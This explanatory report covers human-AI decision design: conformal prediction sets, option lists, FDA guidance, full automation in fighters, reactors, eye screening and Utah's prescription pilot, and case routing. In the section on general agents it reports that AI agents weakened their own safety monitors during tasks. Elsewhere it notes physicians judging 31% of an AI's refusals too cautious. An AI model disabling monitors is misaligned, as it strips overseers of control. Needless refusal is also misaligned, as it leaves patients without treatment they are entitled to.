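A clinic could also have the doctor list the treatments and the AI remove any that conflict with the patient's other medicines, or have the AI produce a long list for the doctor to narrow. If the AI removes a treatment without the doctor knowing, she can't object, as she could to a ranking that showed her every treatment. It is therefore safer for the AI to remove treatments by explicit rules, such as excluding any that conflict with a recorded allergy, than to drop whatever looks less promising.

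### How a prediction set works

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding which options to show. It suits steps with one right answer from a fixed list, such as identifying which of four skin conditions a patient has. The AI gives each condition a probability, but these may be too high or too low. The method corrects for this with a *calibration sample*, a set of past cases with known answers.

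Each past case gets a score of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the AI gave to the right answer. A high score means that the AI considered the right answer unlikely. The clinic then chooses α, the share of cases in which it will accept a set that leaves out the right answer. With *n* past cases, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

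That score is the threshold, *q*. For a new patient, the set contains every condition with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

Suppose a clinic has nine past cases, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and wants sets that contain the right answer 80% of the time. Then α is 0.2 and *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.70, so the set includes every condition with a probability of at least 30%.

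| Condition | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 85% | 45% |
| Psoriasis | 8% | 35% |
| Ringworm | 5% | 15% |
| Scabies | 2% | 5% |
| **Prediction set** | Eczema | Eczema, psoriasis |

The doctor sees one option for patient A and two for patient B, so she can judge how unsure the AI is from the length of the list. If no condition reaches 30%, the list would be empty, so the AI should show her all four conditions.

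The method works because a new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places among the nine old scores, provided the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are poor, although the sets must then be larger to contain the right answer as often.

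The 80% is an average across patients, so the sets might contain the right answer for 90% of patients with common conditions and only 30% of those with rare ones. The guarantee also no longer holds if the patients change, for example because scabies starts to spread at a local school. Nine cases are too few for real use, because an unlucky sample could give a threshold that is much too strict or too loose. A 95% target needs at least 19 cases to produce any threshold, and several hundred to produce a stable one.

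### Longer lists and harder choices

A higher target makes the list more likely to contain the right answer, but it also makes the list longer and the choice harder. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system designed around this trade-off. The system requires the person to choose from the list, and it searches for the target at which they will be right most often.

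When a doctor chooses from a set of options the AI offers, her accuracy is the chance that the set contains the right answer, multiplied by the chance that she picks it when it is there. The table uses invented figures for a doctor choosing among 12 conditions.

| Target | Average number of options | Right choice when the set contains it | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 | 97% | 78% |
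| 95% | 2.6 | 91% | 86% |
| 99% | 6 | 80% | 79% |
| No AI | 12 | 75% | 75% |

The doctor does best with a list that includes the right answer 95% of the time. A list that includes it 99% of the time leaves in too many conditions that she might confuse with the right one.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports a study with 2,751 participants in which people who had to choose from the AI's list of options did better than people who could also choose something else. They did better even though they were bound to be wrong whenever the list omitted the right answer.

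*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains why. When people could choose answers outside the set, they sometimes found a right answer that it had missed, but more often they got a case wrong even though the set contained the right answer. Wrongly leaving the set in a small number of cases is enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose the sets contain the right answer in 950 of 1,000 cases, and people who can choose outside them find the right answer in 20 of the other 50. They do worse overall if they also leave the set in more than 20 cases that they would otherwise have got right, which is about 2% of the 950.

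Whether people do better with sets than without help is a separate question. Cresswell and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, conclude from their experiments that people can use the sets effectively. They also criticise an earlier comparison between sets and single answers because the experimenters hand-picked images to highlight cases where the AI's top answer was wrong.

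A rule against choosing an option outside the AI's list makes sense only when the AI has all the relevant information. It would be a bad rule for a doctor who knows something that isn't in the patient's file, such as a recent trip to a country where a particular infection is common. A clinic could instead let doctors go outside the list if they give a reason or get a colleague's opinion. That should prevent some careless choices without blocking well-founded ones, though the experiment didn't test it.

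### Pilots and control tasks in the 1990s

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people perform a simulated control task. They varied whether the person or the computer monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and carried it out.

People benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen option, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the options themselves recovered less well. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and understood the situation better, but results improved only slightly.

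However, performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. People may have lost time comparing the computer's ideas with their own, which matters more in a fast-moving simulation than in a treatment discussion. Still, the result is a reason to test a shared list rather than assume that two sources of ideas are better than one.

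Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what happens when the computer's option comes first. They asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten could only sketch routes on a map, while the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and automatically saw a suggested route at the start.

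The computer's routes helped pilots on a flight from Oakland to Joliet. Of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes, four went south of a storm, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three of those ten had never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who had access to the computer's routes, 19 went north.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer gave bad advice. It treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. One of the ten sketchers chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who saw the suggestion automatically. With such small groups, the difference could easily be chance. But the comments Layton and colleagues recorded while the pilots worked may show how an early suggestion can mislead.

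Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's suggestion, an eastern route, explored other kinds of route in detail. Several worked out a western route, rejected it only because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's suggestion by default. They didn't seem to consider that the storms beside the eastern route might move or grow. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

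On a third flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, pilots could pass north or south of a storm. The northern route was three minutes faster and used about 2% less fuel, but the storm was drifting north. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route for the extra safety. A computer that offered only the fastest route would have hidden a choice on which professionals reasonably disagree.

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south of it, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose between them. They caution that pilots might then fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that a suggested route is poor, so they recommend keeping the tools that let people build their own routes.

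### What an operator's option list contains

A more recent design comes from researchers and network operators in power, rail and air traffic. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype screen for a power-grid control room. When a line is overloaded, the screen shows an alert and a list of recommended actions, each with indicators of its likely impact. In the example, the operator can change the connections at a substation or reduce a generator's output by 3 megawatts. The screen also shows a live view of the grid and a timeline of events.

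The two actions differ in kind, like routes north and south of a storm. A list of reductions of 3, 4 and 5 megawatts would have been longer but given the operator less to choose between. Grid engineers now mostly search for solutions by hand and check them in a simulator, so even a short list could save them time.

The list should also show how long each option stays available. Mussi and colleagues define the *last time to decide* as the deadline minus the time an action takes to work. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes, an operator has 8 minutes to choose an action that takes 12 minutes, but 18 minutes to choose one that takes 2. Without those figures, she could spend 10 minutes comparing options and find that it was too late to use the better one.

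In a railway control centre, a dispatcher's options are to change a train's speed, route or platform. A change in one place can delay trains elsewhere, so the dispatcher needs to see the effect on the whole network. The AI can propose alternatives, or it can act as a verifier and check the dispatcher's own plan.

Air-traffic supervisors decide when to split a region of airspace into smaller sectors or merge them again. In one proposed system, the AI displays possible layouts on a map, and the supervisor can ask for an explanation or adjust a layout. At higher levels of automation, the AI would either put a layout into effect with the supervisor's consent or do so without it, in which case she could only revise the result.

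The paper makes a proposal without testing it, so it doesn't show that operators make better decisions with such lists. It also proposes that the AI learn from operators' choices. That could make the lists more relevant, but if busy operators usually take whatever is at the top, their choices will reinforce the AI's ranking whether or not it was right.

### Steering by order, defaults and omissions

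The design of a list can steer people even when they are free to choose anything on it. They may pay most attention to the first option, or keep a default because changing it takes effort. They also can't choose an option the list omits unless they think of it themselves.

Steering can have a good purpose. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six tools added to electronic health records, one of which moved guideline-recommended drugs, such as metformin for diabetes, to the top of clinicians' lists. In a pilot at two clinics, adherence to a guideline for older adults with diabetes rose by about 5 percentage points, but the full randomised trial found no benefit. The researchers tested the tools together, so neither result isolates the effect of list order. The results still suggest that putting an option first won't reliably change what experienced clinicians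 prescribe.

A software supplier could use the same method to favour a drug whose manufacturer had paid for the top place. A doctor can guard against this more easily if the software shows how the list is sorted, such as by effectiveness, price or risk of side effects. If the AI has no good reason to prefer one option, the software can shuffle the options. When the choice depends on the patient's preferences, it is better to have no default, so that somebody has to choose.

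Shuffling also lets a clinic measure the effect of order. If four reasonable treatments appear in random order, each position should get about 25% of the choices. If the first position gets 40%, the order is influencing decisions.

Omissions are harder to detect because the list looks complete without the missing option. The software can show how many options it removed and why, with a link to the full list. A clinic can also ask a specialist to suggest treatments for 50 past patients without seeing the AI's lists, then count how many of the specialist's good suggestions the AI left out. For an individual decision, the doctor can write down her first idea before opening the list, then ask why if it isn't there.

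### Lists and directives in US guidance

American regulators have treated a list of options more leniently than a single instruction. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. These include that it supports or provides recommendations, and that it lets the professional review the basis for them so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

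In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted "recommendations" from clinical decision support software to mean a list of options, so software that gave one specific output didn't qualify for the exemption. FDA argued that people might be more prone to automation bias when they saw a single answer, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. The law firm Sidley objected in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one answer is by far the most likely. The extra options take time to read and may make a weak option look reasonable.

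FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced that version on January 29. Under the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that offers a list of options, prioritised or not, still qualifies, but software that gives a specific directive still doesn't. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements on software that recommends it and meets the other conditions. For example, software may recommend a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

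Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) states that software with a single recommendation can now count as exempt, but FDA's text promises only not to enforce the rules. That is less secure than an exemption because, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, FDA can withdraw the promise for a product or a whole category. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that FDA hasn't explained how a developer should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate". The closest thing to a definition in the January 29 text is an example in which software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

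The new guidance still discusses automation bias, but that passage no longer claims that a single answer makes it worse. The evidence for that claim was weak. The flight-planning experiment doesn't settle the question, because none of the pilots were automatically shown several routes. A prioritised list may also do little to prevent this bias. If doctors nearly always take the first option, the list works much like a directive, yet the FDA treats the two differently.

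FDA's device requirements apply to software for urgent decisions no matter how many options it offers. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can be exempt, but software that predicts one within the next 24 hours can't. FDA reasons that a professional who has to act immediately probably won't have time to review the basis for any recommendation.

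## When should a step run with no person involved?

A machine may have to act alone when nobody has time to review its recommendation. Full automation can also be justified when errors do little harm and can be reversed, when a machine can check the result, or when human review doesn't improve the result. Any one of these four grounds can be enough, but each needs different evidence.

### Four grounds for full automation

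A step may need to run with no person involved because a person couldn't act in time. A bank with two seconds to accept a card payment can't ask a clerk to review it, and a fighter pilot who has fainted can't pull the plane out of a dive.

An automated step can repeat a minor, reversible error many times before anyone notices. A clinic can easily correct one reminder that lists the wrong phone number, but if it sends 400 reminders a day and staff discover the error after three days, they have 1,200 messages to correct. The relevant harm is therefore that of one error multiplied by the number that will occur before someone stops the system.

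A machine may be able to check the result. When software exports a book cover for the printer, another program can measure the page size and image resolution and hold back any file that fails. Nobody has to look at the files that pass, as long as the program tests everything that matters. A flawless file of the wrong book's cover would pass unless the program also compared the titles.

*Human review may not improve the result*, because reviewers can spoil good work as well as fix bad work. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of its correct results that she wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

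*r* × *e* > *o* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 1% of its correct results. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, then in 1,000 cases she fixes 25 errors and creates about 10, so her review improves the results. If the AI errs in only 1% of cases, she fixes 5 errors and still creates about 10, so her review makes the results worse.

To rely on this ground, a clinic has to compare the AI alone with the AI plus its reviewer on the same cases. Even if the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, she may still catch its mistakes. The severity of errors matters too, since a reviewer who fixes five fatal errors could do more good than harm even if she creates ten trivial ones. Anthropic's test of command approvals came close to such a comparison, and its human testers added very little to the classifier.

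### Why speed can matter more than the stakes

A rule that people must make every life-or-death decision assumes that someone could make it in time. When nobody can, nothing will be done unless the machine acts. Suppose a system that automatically pulls a plane up saved only nine in ten unconscious pilots. A careful, conscious pilot might do better, but with the pilot unconscious, the alternative is no pull-up at all.

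The argument also depends on what happens when the machine acts by mistake. An unnecessary pull-up spoils a manoeuvre, and an unnecessary reactor shutdown loses the owner some electricity sales. Missile defence allows just as little time, but a mistaken launch can kill. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet it had misidentified as a missile, killing both airmen. Speed is a much better reason to automate a step that makes things safer by default than one that fires a weapon.

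A step that runs unattended needs a defined trigger, limits on what it can do, a way for people to override it, and a record of what it did. The table lists these for four cases where errors can do serious harm.

| Step | Trigger | Limits | Override | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the ground in a fighter | The last moment at which a pull-up would still clear the ground | One manoeuvre, after which the pilot has control again | The pilot can override it | Flight data and cockpit display video |
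| Shutting down a reactor | Enough sensors agree that a reading has passed its limit | Shutdown only | Operators can start a shutdown, but not stop one partway | Event log and a report to the regulator |
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Staff photograph an eligible patient's eyes | One disease, an approved camera, adults without a previous diagnosis | A doctor can refer the patient anyway | Images and result |
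| Renewing a prescription in Utah | The patient asks for a renewal | Listed medicines, for 30, 60 or 90 days, with no change of treatment | The patient or pharmacist can call in a physician | Log of every decision point |

### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't reacted by the last safe moment, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

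Its designers made it act that late because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that took over too early would get in their way and tempt them to switch it off.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. His instructor, in another aircraft, understood the problem straight away but could only shout over the radio for him to recover. An automatic system pulled the plane up, and the student came round and survived. An older kind of system that only sounded a warning would have failed too, because the student was unconscious and couldn't respond.

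The system protects against only one kind of accident. It relies on its map, and it doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft.

### Shutting down a reactor

A reactor protection system compares readings such as power, pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits. In a typical design, four sets of sensors measure the same thing, and the system shuts the reactor down when any two show a reading past its limit. One broken sensor can't cause or prevent a shutdown. In most pressurised-water reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The system only has to cut the current, and the rods drop in within a few seconds, as they also do if the power fails.

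Nuclear rules also limit how soon a plant's designers may rely on an operator. German rules generally require automatic systems to cope with an accident for the first 30 minutes without human help. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets minimum times that vary with the type of event and include time for operators to diagnose the problem before acting. Operators may act sooner, but the plant's safety can't depend on it.

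Early human action can itself be a risk, as it was in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and emergency cooling pumps later started without human action. Operators misread how much water the reactor held and reduced the flow from the pumps, which contributed to the partial meltdown.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that screens for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then refers the patient to a specialist, advises another screening in 12 months, or reports that the images are too poor to use. A specialist examines the patients it refers, so the results that nobody checks are mostly negative.

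In the main trial, led by the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, the software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, it would find about 87 of them, miss about 13, and refer about 84 other people unnecessarily.

Many patients wait months for a specialist's examination or never get one, so an AI screening that misses 13 of every 100 patients with the disease can still find more cases than referral to a specialist. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI screening at a clinic visit completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. At that rate, even a perfect specialist would find only 22 of every 100 patients with the disease. If everyone completes the AI screening, it finds more cases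 unless more than 87% of referred patients see the specialist.

The disease usually progresses slowly, so the next screening may catch a missed case in time. That depends on the patient coming back, and a negative result might make her less likely to return.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

A prescription renewal can usually wait a day for a doctor, so the case for automating it is harder to make. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic test whether its AI can renew prescriptions alone. Patients verify their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The AI checks a national database for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and applies clinical guidelines. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. It can't issue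 new prescriptions or renew controlled substances.

Under the agreement, physicians review each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. They review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The step becomes fully automated in the second phase, because the patient may already have the medicine by the time a physician reads the file. Fortune (2026) described the pilot at its launch as having "no doctor required", which was the goal, but the agreement still required a physician to review each renewal first at that stage.

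One argument for automation is that human review adds little. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that ordinary renewals often get little individual review, though it concedes that national data are limited.

Doctors have objected to this reasoning. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argues that a renewal can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreeing with physicians doesn't by itself show that the AI is safe to act alone. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

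The AI may also lack the information it needs to recognise a risky case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. The AI can ask a patient taking thyroid medicine whether she has had her blood test, but she may not remember the result.

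Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. The 97% figure favors the AI because physicians sought a second opinion only after a disagreement, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious. Doctronic could loosen the system to approve more of these cases, but it would need to test the system again.

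The pilot's current phase is unclear. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that in July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase seven months after the partnership began. Nonalgorithmic described the service as available in November. By the end of September, the service had received 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

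The public should be able to find out more, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish quarterly reports giving a pilot's phase and the dates of any changes (*Regulatory Relief Process*). The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year, so the state had to decide this autumn whether to extend it. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment to other companies.

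### How many cases without a failure?

If an AI fails with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* cases with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, that is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Showing that an AI fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases with no failures. If the AI fails once, it takes about 47,000 cases in total.

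A perfect record for the first 250 patients in Utah's pilot would only rule out an error rate above 1.2%, counting one renewal per patient. A perfect record for 1,250 patients would lower that limit to 0.24%, or about one renewal in 400. That would be reassuring for cough medicine but not for the blood thinners on the list. If the 13 safety concerns were justified, the pilot's record hasn't been perfect.

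The calculation assumes that auditors notice every failure. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The limit also applies only to the system and conditions that produced the record. A new model, a new group of patients or a change in the guidelines can make old cases poor evidence, so each change needs at least some fresh testing.

Failures can also occur together. If an error in a drug database affects 100 renewals at once, those renewals are closer to one test than to 100. If cases always succeeded or failed in batches of 100, 30,000 cases without a failure would amount to only 300 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1% instead of 0.01%.

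A shared cause can also make back-up equipment fail together. Suppose each of a reactor's four sensor channels fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and a shutdown needs two working channels. If the channels fail independently, the system fails about four times in a million. But if a shared fault disables all four channels once in every 1,000 times, the system fails about 250 times as often.

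In 1983, two circuit breakers at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to open after an automatic signal to shut down the reactor. Either breaker opening would have been enough to shut it down, but both had the same fault. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. The breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had ordered a shutdown at almost the same moment. Investigators found the earlier failure in the plant's computer record.

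Some systems act too rarely to build up thousands of real cases. A fighter jet may never need its automatic pull-up, so engineers have to create dangerous situations in simulators and test flights. Those tests can include events that ordinary use wouldn't produce for years, but only if someone thinks of them.

### Safeguards that replace case-by-case review

*Limits on scope* work best when ordinary software can enforce them. A program can easily reject a medicine that isn't on a list. A rule that the AI must refer "complex" patients to a physician is much harder to enforce, because the AI has to recognise the complexity first. A clinic can also automate only the cases in which the AI is confident, but this limit also relies on the AI's judgement, and its confidence may be misplaced.

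*Sampling audits* can detect common faults but are slow to find rare ones. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and starts getting 1% wrong. A random audit of 5% has only a 39% chance of including at least one error that month, and an audit of 10% has a 63% chance. In Utah, the AI completed fewer than 70 renewals a month on average, so a 10% audit would cover about seven and, at the same error rate, have only about a 7% chance of including an error. A small service should audit a much larger share of its cases, starting with the riskiest.

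*Alarms* can react faster, because software can check every case for signs of trouble. If the share of requests that the AI approves jumps from 72% to 95% overnight, something has probably changed, even if no single approval looks wrong. Complaints and queries from pharmacists can also reveal problems. Utah's agreement requires AI-issued renewals to be labeled for pharmacists, who can refer them to one of Doctronic's physicians.

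*Rollback* means undoing what the step has done. A pharmacy can cancel a renewal until the patient collects it, so a short delay before dispensing would leave time for an alarm to flag an error. Once the patient has collected it, someone has to phone them. The operator should also keep the previous version of the software to go back to if an update causes errors. Rollback gets harder with time, because later steps in the workflow may already have used the faulty result.

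A *safe stopping state* is a condition in which the system can remain until someone takes over. For a fighter jet, this is a climb away from the ground. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so it needs cooling as well as shutdown to reach a safe stopping state. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then knocked out power for cooling, and three cores melted.

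Doing nothing isn't always safe in medicine either. If the Utah system stops while a patient is running out of apixaban, a blood thinner on its list, her risk of a stroke may rise. The safe response is to pass her request to a physician quickly, so the service needs physicians available even if the AI normally works without them. Pilots and operators also need to practice for automation failures, since they may lose skills they no longer use.

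### Narrow devices and general agents

The collision-avoidance system has one trigger and one manoeuvre. It can act at the wrong time or fail to act, but it can't decide to change the flight plan as well to protect the pilot. A general AI agent chooses from a much wider range of actions, and it has to work out from ordinary language which of them its user would allow. According to AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. The company couldn't say whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

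An agent's clean record is also harder to interpret than a record of 30,000 similar prescription renewals, which test roughly the same step each time. Even if an agent has completed as many jobs, very few of them may resemble the next one. For example, a year of sorting files safely is little evidence that an agent will delete them safely.

An agent needs limits that don't depend on how well it understands its instructions. For example, a publisher that wants its archive reorganised overnight can give the agent access to a copy and no password for the original. A separate program that the agent can't change can then check that every file is still there before the copy replaces the original.

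## Should every case of the same step be handled in the same way?

An AI may be reliable on most cases of a step and unreliable on the rest. Suppose a clinic uses patients' photographs of their moles to decide who needs an urgent appointment. The clinic could show a doctor every photograph along with the AI's opinion, or it could use *case routing*, which sends some photographs to the AI alone, some to the doctor alone, and perhaps some to both.

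### Judging every case together

When a person and an AI judge every case together, they do worse on average than the better of the two would do alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people, AI, and the two together performed. On average, the pair scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone but 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone.

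The losses came from decision tasks, in which people choose between fixed options. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

It also mattered whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI was 73% accurate both at recognising birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI's help. They got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with help, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at telling when to overrule it.

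Those experiments used older AI, but newer ones had similar results. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers pooled 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the first analysis. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from the small minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

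People might do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the papers from the 2024 study and notes that most of the experiments didn't give people feedback on their answers. In those that did, people and AI together did somewhat better, though the evidence is tentative.

Dividing the work might also help. Only three of the 106 older experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show a benefit. In the newer analysis, pairs that divided the work did better than pairs that didn't, but the experiments may have differed in other ways.

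### When should the AI pass on a case?

The basic rule for dividing cases comes from C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on machine recognition. Under *Chow's rule*, the machine decides a case itself if the expected loss from an error is lower than the loss from passing the case on. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), passing on a case is a fifth as bad as an error, so the machine decides only when it is more than 80% sure.

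Suppose a wrong decision about a mole wastes 200 minutes and a doctor takes 10 minutes to examine a photograph (all the figures here are invented). Doctors get 5% of photographs wrong, which adds an expected 10 minutes per case, so passing a case to a doctor takes an expected 20 minutes in total. The AI should therefore decide a case itself when its chance of error is below 10% (20/200).

In practice, missing a melanoma is much worse than arranging an unnecessary appointment. Suppose we count a missed urgent case as a loss of 1,000 minutes, an unnecessary appointment as a loss of 30, and passing a case to the doctor still as a loss of 20. The AI should then answer "not urgent" only if the chance of an urgent problem is below 2%, but it can answer "urgent" whenever that chance is above about 33%. The doctor sees the photographs that fall between those thresholds.

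Chow's rule treats the doctor as equally good at every case. *Learning to defer*, a method that Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, also accounts for which cases the person handles well or badly. In Mozannar and Sontag's version (*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, 2020), the software learns both to answer cases and to choose whether it or the expert should answer each one. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues likewise argue in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) that good automation depends on estimating both the machine's and the person's error for each case.

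The table applies both methods to four photographs, going back to a cost of 200 minutes for any error.

| Photograph | AI's chance of error | Doctor's chance of error | Cost if AI decides | Cost if doctor decides | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, ordinary mole | 4% | 2% | 8 | 14 | AI | AI |
| Blurred picture | 15% | 20% | 30 | 50 | Doctor | AI |
| Mole beside an old scar | 8% | 1% | 16 | 12 | AI | Doctor |
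| Unusual colour | 30% | 5% | 60 | 20 | Doctor | Doctor |

Chow's rule leads to a total expected cost of 94 minutes, and learning to defer to 70. The AI is unsure about the blurred picture, but the doctor would do even worse. With the scar, the AI is fairly sure, but the doctor is nearly always right. (The best response to a blurred picture is probably to ask for another one, which neither method considers.)

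Learning to defer needs many past cases that record both the doctor's decision and the right answer, which a small clinic may not have. Chow's rule needs only the doctor's average error rate and a trustworthy estimate of the AI's.

Giving each case to either the AI or a person can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a case in which the AI has a patient's vital signs and an expert knows the medical history. Suppose there are four equally likely diagnoses, and each source rules out a different half of them. Whoever gets the case must guess between two diagnoses, so half the answers will be wrong however the clinic divides the cases. If the expert typed the history into the AI, only one diagnosis would remain. Assigning each case to one party therefore works best when both have much the same information but differ in which cases they handle well.

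### An experiment with fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) compared joint judgement with routing in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked people recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

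In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate for every statement. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment was useful. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance.

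The participants gave the AI's estimates roughly the right weight but were too sure of their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study found the opposite in radiologists, who judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. A clinic should therefore find out which problem its staff have before telling them to trust the AI more.

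The second stage tested several ways of dividing the work, with a new group of people. In the last two rows of the table, the AI alone decided the statements it was fairly confident about, and people decided the rest.

| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who always see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
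| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Routing did better than both joint judgement and the AI alone. It also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, because people never saw the statements the AI decided. Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining statements made no significant difference, presumably because people learn very little from an estimate near 50%.

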